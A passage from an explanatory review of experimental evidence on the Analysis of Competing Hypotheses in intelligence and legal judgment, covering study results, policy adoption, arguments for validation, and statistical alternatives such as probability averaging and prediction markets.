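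Nobody has conclusively established the cause of the explosion. The participants considered three possibilities: a crewman had rammed the powder bags into the gun too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read the evidence in four rounds of 15 items. Many items were a paragraph long, and some contained conflicting expert testimony. After each round, the participants divided 100 points among the hypotheses. The 12 people in the ACH group filled in a table as they read, while the other 12 filled one in at the end.

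Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias by correlating people's confidence in a hypothesis with how favourably they rated the next round of evidence for it. A higher correlation means more bias.

| | ACH group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | .28 | .36 |
| With analytic experience | .30 | .18 |
| Without analytic experience | .19 | .77 |

Only the difference in the last row is significant (*p* < .001). This striking result favours ACH, but it compares seven people with five, and the test treats nine correlated observations from each person as independent. The researchers also had not planned to compare people by experience. Karvetski and Mandel consider the whole study too small to rely on for either its positive or its negative findings.

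ACH users' mistakes were also more balanced. They treated neutral evidence as counting for or against a hypothesis no less often than the control group did, but in the later rounds 53 of their 101 errors favoured the hypothesis, compared with 61 of the control group's 78. This tendency to treat neutral evidence as support was not tied to the hypotheses that people already believed, so it was not confirmation bias in the usual sense.

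The researchers had arranged the evidence so that friction looked weak at first and strongest by the end. Average confidence in friction rose from 23 to 32 points in the ACH group and fell from 30 to 29 in the control group. That difference was not significant, and both groups still put ramming first. Participants received no rule for combining their ratings, so the study tested the table and the advice to attend to contrary evidence but not the inconsistency score. The table should be the most helpful part of ACH when evidence is abundant. The results are consistent with a benefit to novices but do not establish one, and they show no benefit for experienced analysts. In an earlier experiment by Robert Folker, which Cheikes and colleagues cite, ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

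Karvetski and Mandel suggest that experience might matter because following a procedure takes attention away from the subject, which may hurt the best analysts most, while the worst may gain from the structure. In an experiment that bears on this indirectly, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Action*, had 15 language models propose hypotheses for 988 cases drawn from sources such as accident reports and scientific papers, with the conclusions removed. In one condition, the models could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH. The weakest model gained 88 points and one of the strongest lost nearly 60, on a scale where the models' unaided ratings spanned more than 360 points. Across all 15, however, a model's initial strength had almost no relationship to its gain (a correlation of −.10). The experiment did not isolate ACH, and it tested inventing hypotheses more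 than choosing between them.

### Tests in intelligence and law

In 2019 Martha Whitesmith, who had recently completed a doctorate at King's College London, published a test of the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office teaches to British intelligence staff. The test was one of the more realistic ones because its scenario drew on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. Whitesmith looked for confirmation bias and for serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes how much weight people give it. ACH did not significantly reduce the share of participants who showed either. The possibility that a source was lying had the most influence on participants' judgments of credibility.

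The main weakness is again the sample. Only seven of the 46 participants came from British intelligence, and the rest were university staff and students. Whitesmith calculated that the experiment had a 78% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 45% chance of detecting a medium one. The results therefore make a large benefit doubtful but provide little evidence about a moderate one.

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) had a larger sample of 191 law students. The researchers described a criminal case with a main suspect and let each student choose six of 24 questions, half of which would bring out incriminating information and half exonerating. They expected students to look for evidence of guilt, and expected ACH to counteract this. Instead, students in both groups preferred the exonerating questions and gave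 more weight to the answers.

Neither group showed a bias towards guilt, so there was none for ACH to correct. The control group had received general information about biases, which might also reduce bias, so the experiment did not compare ACH with unaided judgment. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table. The experiment suggests that a short lesson in ACH may not get people to use it, but it cannot show how the method affects people who follow it.

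A later experiment ran into a similar problem. In 2025, Jana Otzipka gave 222 law students an ambiguous homicide case and found no confirmation bias to reduce, according to Product on Purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of thinking techniques. Students who used ACH became more confident in their assessments of guilt. The entry treats this as confidence without accuracy, but an ambiguous case has no known answer to check their confidence against. Still, a method that made people surer without making them more accurate would be dangerous.

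In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) then tried to create a bias for ACH to remove. They chose adversarial allegiance, the tendency experts often have to lean towards the side that hires them. Their 159 participants were psychologists and psychology students who knew how German experts assess witnesses' credibility. All read the same file on an alleged case of child sexual abuse, after each was told that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them.

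This time the experts showed some bias. The two sides' experts did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the allegation, but those hired by the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer (*p* = .047). ACH did not significantly change either the ratings or the choice of evidence. On a scale from −1 to +1, the gap between the two sides' choice of evidence was 0.23 with ACH and 0.14 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

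The control group in this experiment was an unusually demanding comparison. German courts already expect these experts to consider alternative explanations and try to rule them out, and Otzipka and Volbert reminded the control group of this, so they were testing whether the table adds anything to a looser version of the same idea. They had planned for 206 participants but could not find enough people with the right knowledge, which left them an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

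### Turning the table on its side

In 2024 Dhami, Belton and colleagues tested the layout of the ACH table separately from the rest of the method. In Study 1, they gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. One group saw the usual layout, with hypotheses across the top, another saw hypotheses down the side, and a third read the information as text. In the main problem, people who counted only supportive evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who also considered contrary evidence would choose B.

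Most people with the hypotheses down the side chose B, while most of those with the ACH layout or the text chose A. The difference between the layouts was significant (*p* = .009), but it comes from a single problem. Two further problems tested whether people would switch from A to B when the credibility of the evidence changed. Among those who chose A at first, between 75% and 78% switched in each group, so layout made no real difference. That comparison leaves out the people who started with B, who made up 35% of the text group and 15% to 18% of the other two. Dhami and colleagues suggest that reading along a row makes it easier to consider all the evidence on one hypothesis before turning to the next. If the result holds up, putting the hypotheses in rows would be an easy fix. The study does not test the whole method, because the participants neither learned ACH nor rated the evidence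 themselves.

Study 2 examined whether analysts have the bias that ACH is supposed to correct. Of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, 66% weighed evidence both for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supportive evidence and 15% only on contrary evidence. Nearly all of the first group responded to changes in credibility, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes, did. That group had only nine people, who may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to their strategy.

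### What the 2024 review concluded

The cognitive scientist John Wilcox and Mandel published a critical review of the research in 2024. They found seven articles describing six experiments: the *Iowa* study, the experiment with 50 British analysts (reported in two articles), the two Canadian experiments from 2020, Whitesmith's, and the one by Maegherman and colleagues. They concluded that ACH as a whole has "little to no overall benefit" for the quality of judgment and may even harm it, though some parts of it might be useful. Rating each clue against every hypothesis may be one such part, since the British analysts who did this were much better at recognising which clues were informative.

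The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. No experiment showed an overall improvement, even though the tasks and participants differed considerably. The evidence of harm is less consistent. ACH users gave less coherent probabilities in the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, and fewer British analysts used base rates with ACH than without it. But the larger of the two Canadian experiments found no loss of coherence apart from the borderline result on reliability. Several findings of no benefit also come from samples too small to rule out a moderate benefit, or from groups with little bias to reduce.

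Mandel co-wrote four of the seven articles he reviewed, and those four cover three of the six experiments. The case against ACH does not depend on his work alone. Whitesmith found no benefit, nor did Maegherman and colleagues, and Otzipka and Volbert have since added another negative result. However, the evidence on the accuracy of probabilities comes mainly from Mandel's group.

Few of the participants were analysts. A reader's notes on the review, posted on the annotation site Hypothesis (2024), list the samples, which add up to 685 people. Only 57 were intelligence staff, and another 12, in the *Iowa* study, had analytic experience. The same reader suggests that Heuer's ideas may have spread so widely that analysts in the control groups had already absorbed them. That might explain why the British analysts showed little confirmation bias without ACH, but it is less likely to explain the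 law students' results.

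## The argument for testing techniques before agencies adopt them

Heuer's ideas spread through intelligence agencies well before anyone had good evidence that they worked. Mandel and colleagues describe the early structured techniques as largely optional aids. Governments became stricter about their use after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which exposed serious intelligence failures. The reforms that followed in the United States, Britain and other Western countries aimed, among other things, to make analysts less biased.

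### How ACH became official practice

Mandel and colleagues write that the US *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* made structured techniques mandatory, but the act's wording is looser. Section 1017 told the Director of National Intelligence, a new post overseeing all the American intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Section 1019 set up regular reviews of finished intelligence, in which reviewers should check for alternative analyses where appropriate. Neither section mentions ACH or structured techniques. Wilcox and Mandel explained in their 2024 review that "alternative analysis" was a common name for these techniques at the time, so the act certainly encouraged them. But an agency could have complied by having a second team argue against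 a report, without using ACH.

The main American rules today are in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Director reapproved in June 2023, according to the government web page *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts must use "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias". They should also assess plausible alternative hypotheses and make their judgments as accurate as possible. Agencies must train analysts in the standards every year and evaluate their reports against them. The directive does not prescribe particular techniques or mention ACH.

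ACH owes its official standing mainly to manuals and courses. The US Defense Intelligence Agency explained in *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) that it had built its foundation courses for analysts on structured techniques. In a 2009 primer with nearly the same title, which the CIA still offers on its website, the US government described ACH as "a highly effective technique when there is a large amount of data". Mandel and colleagues point out that the primer cited no evidence for this. The *Iowa* study, which used abundant evidence, had found no benefit for experienced analysts. Dhami and colleagues note that ACH also features prominently in *Quick Wins for Busy Analysts*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2013 handbook, which presents it as a way to consider all the evidence "as objectively as possible".

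### Why a plausible method still needs a trial

In 2018 Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, best known for his studies of expert forecasting, set out a general case against adopting methods without testing them. They had developed part of it in another article with Welton Chang and Elissabeth Berdini. In their view, agencies follow a "goodness heuristic", in which officials act as if a technique works because it sounds as if it should. But most ideas that sound good fail when scientists test them, so an agency that skips the test will probably adopt some techniques that don't work. Other agencies then copy these techniques to make working together easier and to keep up with accepted practice. The techniques come to look well established, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

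Heuer resisted testing. In August 2010, in an online discussion among intelligence educators, he asked whether common sense wasn't enough to show that analysts do better when they assess inconsistent evidence and start from several hypotheses. He doubted that a good experiment was feasible, and said he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not replicate exactly how agencies use ACH. It is fair to ask for realism, but no experiment reproduces agency work exactly, so this condition would let him dismiss every unwelcome result. Common sense may favour considering several hypotheses, but it does not obviously favour a score that ignores supportive evidence.

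Mandel and Tetlock's next objection is that many biases have an opposite. Trainers warn analysts about overconfidence but rarely about underconfidence, even though Mandel and Alan Barnes had found that strategic intelligence forecasts tended to be underconfident. Suppose events analysts call 70% likely happen 85% of the time. If a warning against overconfidence makes the analysts say 60% instead, the gap grows from 15 points to 25. Warnings about confirmation bias could similarly lead to endless second-guessing. The law students in the experiment by Maegherman and colleagues already leaned towards exonerating evidence, so they did not need a push away from the presumption of guilt. An agency has to measure which way its analysts err, and by how much, before it can choose a correction.

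Techniques can also add noise, meaning errors that scatter in different directions instead of leaning one way. The two kinds of error combine in a simple formula:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. If analysts' probabilities are 10 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5, their average squared error is 100 + 25 = 125. A technique that halves the bias to 5 points but raises the standard deviation to 12 increases the average squared error to 25 + 144 = 169, making the analysts less accurate even though they are less biased. ACH could do this because it leaves so many decisions to its users, including what "consistent" means. Mandel and Tetlock argue that agencies would miss this because they look for bias and pay almost no attention to noise.

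Mandel and Tetlock offer these effects as hypotheses, and little later evidence supports them. No experiment has shown that ACH makes analysts underconfident. The claim about noise has slightly more support, from the borderline result on mirrored cases in the experiment with gang members and street artists. The case for testing holds even if these hypotheses are wrong, because agencies cannot rule out such effects by thinking about how a technique ought to work.

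### What validation would involve

A basic trial would randomly assign analysts to use a technique or not, then give both groups the same problems. To score accuracy, researchers need problems with known answers or questions about the future that events will settle. Mandel and Tetlock want several kinds of task and several measures of success, because a method may help with one and not another. They also want independent research teams to compete, since scientists can become attached to their own ideas too. To measure repeatability, researchers would check whether different analysts reach similar answers from the same evidence, and whether one analyst gives the same answer again later.

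Such trials need not disrupt training much. In the British experiment, the control group took its ACH training afterwards. If a method succeeded in a trial, an agency would still have to test it in daily work, where it could record its forecasts and compare them with what happened. The American directive already makes this easier by assigning a range to each term for likelihood, such as 55–80% for "likely". An agency could then check whether roughly 55–80% of the events it called "likely" occurred.

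The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) had taken a similar position. After hearing presentations in favour of wider use of structured techniques, its committee wanted agencies to judge every method both on its plausibility in the light of basic science and on its performance in conditions as close as possible to those analysts face. The committee objected that ACH ignores how plausible each hypothesis is at the outset, a weakness on the first criterion. There was little evidence of how ACH performed in realistic conditions.

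Little had changed a few years later. The RAND Corporation report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, drew on 2014 interviews with managers, analysts and specialists in methods. None of their agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or what difference the techniques made. Agency reviewers checked samples of finished reports for quality but did not try to assess their accuracy. Heuer had observed in 2009 that no part of the American intelligence community had the authority or resources to test the techniques systematically.

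Artner and colleagues also explain why testing is difficult. A finished report often gives no sign that its writers used a technique, and even when it does, they might have reached the same conclusion without one. The researchers propose interviews, reviews of past reports, statistical comparisons of technique use with quality ratings, and controlled experiments. In their small pilot review, the minority of reports that used structured techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes and implications than the others. This is encouraging, but the techniques may not be the cause, since managers may choose them for questions that call for a broad answer or give the analysts who use them more time. Of the proposed methods, only controlled experiments would separate the effect of a technique from the reasons for using it.

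### The case for keeping ACH

Mandel and Dhami, who worked with intelligence trainers for several years, repeatedly met a "nothing to lose" attitude. Trainers accepted that structured techniques were imperfect but thought them better than leaving analysts to their intuition. Mandel and Tetlock reply that analysts without a set technique can still reason carefully, as many in the British control group did. Analysts using ACH also rely on intuition every time they rate a cell. Defending ACH on these grounds requires evidence that it beats analysts' ordinary reasoning, which the experiments have not found.

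Whether ACH does harm is less certain. Mandel and colleagues calculate a 62% chance that a randomly chosen ACH user in the British experiment was less accurate than a randomly chosen member of the control group, but the experiment had so few analysts that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 50% to about 75%. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find structured techniques too time-consuming, especially for urgent reports. Advocates answered that using one early can save time in editing and coordination later. Agencies could settle this by timing the work, but they do have something to lose by adopting a technique that takes hours and brings no benefit.

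Another defence is that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. In his chapter on the *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends the method for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an audit trail. Artner and colleagues add that structured techniques help groups work together and let readers see how analysts reached a judgment. Kristian Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, values them for making analysts state their reasoning and examine other explanations.

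These would be real benefits, but agencies need evidence for them too. The British results are discouraging on transparency, because conclusions did not always match the tables, but more encouraging on training, because ACH users were good at recognising informative clues. Teamwork is mostly untested, because people worked alone in the main experiments. Researchers could test transparency by giving two groups of readers the same assessment, one with the table and one without, and seeing which group is better at finding a planted error.

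ACH's defenders also can't set accuracy aside altogether. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reasonably replied that agencies use scenarios to describe several possible futures, not to predict one. That reply doesn't work for ACH, which ends with analysts reporting how likely each hypothesis is. If their ranking is no better than the one they would have produced without ACH, the method has failed at one of its main tasks, even if the paperwork is clear.

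Mandel and colleagues reject Stephen Coulthart's conclusion, in a 2017 review of 12 core techniques, that ACH was effective and had a "highly credible evidence base". They object that the studies available then were small, that some had no suitable control group, and that nearly all measured things such as confirmation bias instead of the accuracy of probabilities. Their objection is persuasive. Even Artner and colleagues, who were sympathetic to structured techniques, described the few relevant studies as dated and mixed. Coulthart was also writing before most of the experiments that found no overall benefit.

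In 2024, Wilcox and Mandel advised intelligence organisations not to mandate ACH or training in it. The recommendation is modest, since analysts could still choose the method or borrow parts of it. It doesn't require proof that ACH is harmful, because an agency that makes every analyst learn a technique should have good reason to expect a benefit, and six experiments had failed to find an overall one. Neither the 2004 act nor the current American directive requires ACH, so the advice applies mainly to the people who design courses and set rules for individual agencies.

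### Correcting probabilities after the analysis

Critics of ACH have to say what agencies should do instead, and their proposals need testing too. Mandel and colleagues examined two statistical methods that an agency can apply after its analysts give their probabilities. One is coherentization, which moves a set of probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. The other is aggregation, which here means averaging several analysts' answers.

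Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of .2, .3, .4 and .3, and exactly one of them must be true. The numbers add up to 1.2, which is .2 too much. The nearest set that adds up to 1 comes from sharing the excess equally, so each number falls by .05:

(.2, .3, .4, .3) → (.15, .25, .35, .25)

"Nearest" means the smallest straight-line distance, which here is √(4 × .05²) = .10 and also measures how incoherent the original answers were. A simpler alternative is to divide each number by 1.2, which gives about .17, .25, .33 and .25.

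Mandel and colleagues applied the method to the probabilities from all 50 British analysts and then averaged the results. For comparison, they did the same with random numbers. The table gives the mean absolute error at each stage. The last figure for random answers is calculated from the benchmark, since many random answers average out to about 25% for each tribe.

| | Analysts | Random answers |
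|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | .23 | .33 |
| After coherentization | .15 | .21 |
| After averaging as well | .09 | about .13 |

The two methods together removed 61% of the analysts' error, far more than anyone has achieved with ACH. But random answers improved by a similar amount, so most of the gain cannot have come from the analysts' knowledge. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, which reduced error here because the benchmark probabilities were not very far from 25% each. The final error of .09 was only slightly lower than the .10 that one person could have achieved by copying the base rates from the problem sheet.

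The rankings are better evidence that the analysts knew something. Averaging more of their answers brought the order of the four tribes steadily closer to the correct one, while averaging random answers did not help. Each analyst had picked up a little of the right order, and their differing mistakes partly cancelled out. Coherentization cannot improve the rankings, because subtracting the same amount from every probability leaves their order unchanged. Averaging should therefore be more useful than coherentization to an agency that mainly wants to know which hypothesis is most likely.

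Averaging also has a mathematical guarantee that ACH lacks. The error of an average can never exceed the average error of the individual estimates, so "nothing to lose" is a better argument for averaging than for ACH. An average can still be worse than the best analyst's own answer. Coherentization has a similar guarantee. If the list includes the true hypothesis, the adjusted probabilities cannot be further from the truth in straight-line distance than the originals. But if the true hypothesis is missing, forcing the total to 100% can make the wrong ones look more certain.

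Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that their practical results come from a single problem. Dividing by the total worked slightly better than their main method (.13 against .15), and giving more weight to coherent analysts didn't help, although it had in earlier research. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first three analysts, so agencies could keep costs down by using small groups. They would still need several people to give numerical answers to the same question, which agencies seldom do.

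### Bayesian training and prediction markets

Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested a short lesson in probability on 43 trainees at a Canadian military intelligence school. The lesson taught them to replace percentages with counts of cases and draw the counts as a tree. For example, a disease might affect 1% of people, and a test for it might be positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive, as do about 95 of the other 990. So only 8 of the roughly 103 people who test positive, or nearly 8%, have the disease.

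The trainees solved eight problems before the lesson and eight matching ones right after it. In each, they gave the probabilities that a person belonged to group A and to group B, which should total 100%. The average total rose from 91% to 99%. The share of trainees whose totals were right in all eight problems rose from 54% to 83%, excluding three who had mostly answered 50-50 before the lesson.

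These are large gains, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The two groups in the problems were always the same size, so trainees could ignore base rates without making a mistake. This means the study did not test whether the lesson corrects the neglect of base rates that ACH seemed to encourage. Mandel did not retest the trainees later, but he cites other research in which similar lessons still helped after weeks or months. He also questions how much Bayes' theorem can help while most intelligence assessments use words instead of numbers. Some Canadian intelligence courses adopted the lesson anyway, with more evidence than agencies had when they adopted ACH, but none that the lesson improves real analysis.

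Mandel has been stricter about prediction markets, in which people trade on whether events will happen and the price serves as a forecast. The National Research Council's committee had called for systematic tests of these markets in intelligence. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported that a classified market open to American analysts had made more accurate forecasts than ordinary intelligence reports. That November, Mandel and colleagues cited the result as an example for agencies to learn from. Six months later, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019), Mandel argued that the study could not support Stastny and Lehner's claim.

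The reports seldom contained numerical forecasts, so five analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The analysts did this just after giving their own forecasts on the same questions. The table shows the average Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | .188 |
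| Readers' estimates of what the reports implied | .252 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | .194 |
| Readers' own forecasts after reading and updating | .150 |

The market clearly beat the estimates drawn from the reports. But the five readers, each working alone, did about as well as the market before reading any reports, and marginally better afterwards. Their estimates of what the reports implied also correlated at .52 with their own opinions, so the estimates partly reflected those opinions. People in the market also had the advantage of choosing which questions to answer and when to update.

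Mandel proposes a fairer trial in which analysts working in the usual way and analysts using a prediction market answer the same questions. Some of the first group would express likelihood in the official terms, which researchers would convert into numbers, and others would give numbers themselves. The comparison would show how much of any difference comes from the market and how much from the vagueness of words. He thinks such trials are simple in principle and that the main obstacle is how rarely agencies allow them.
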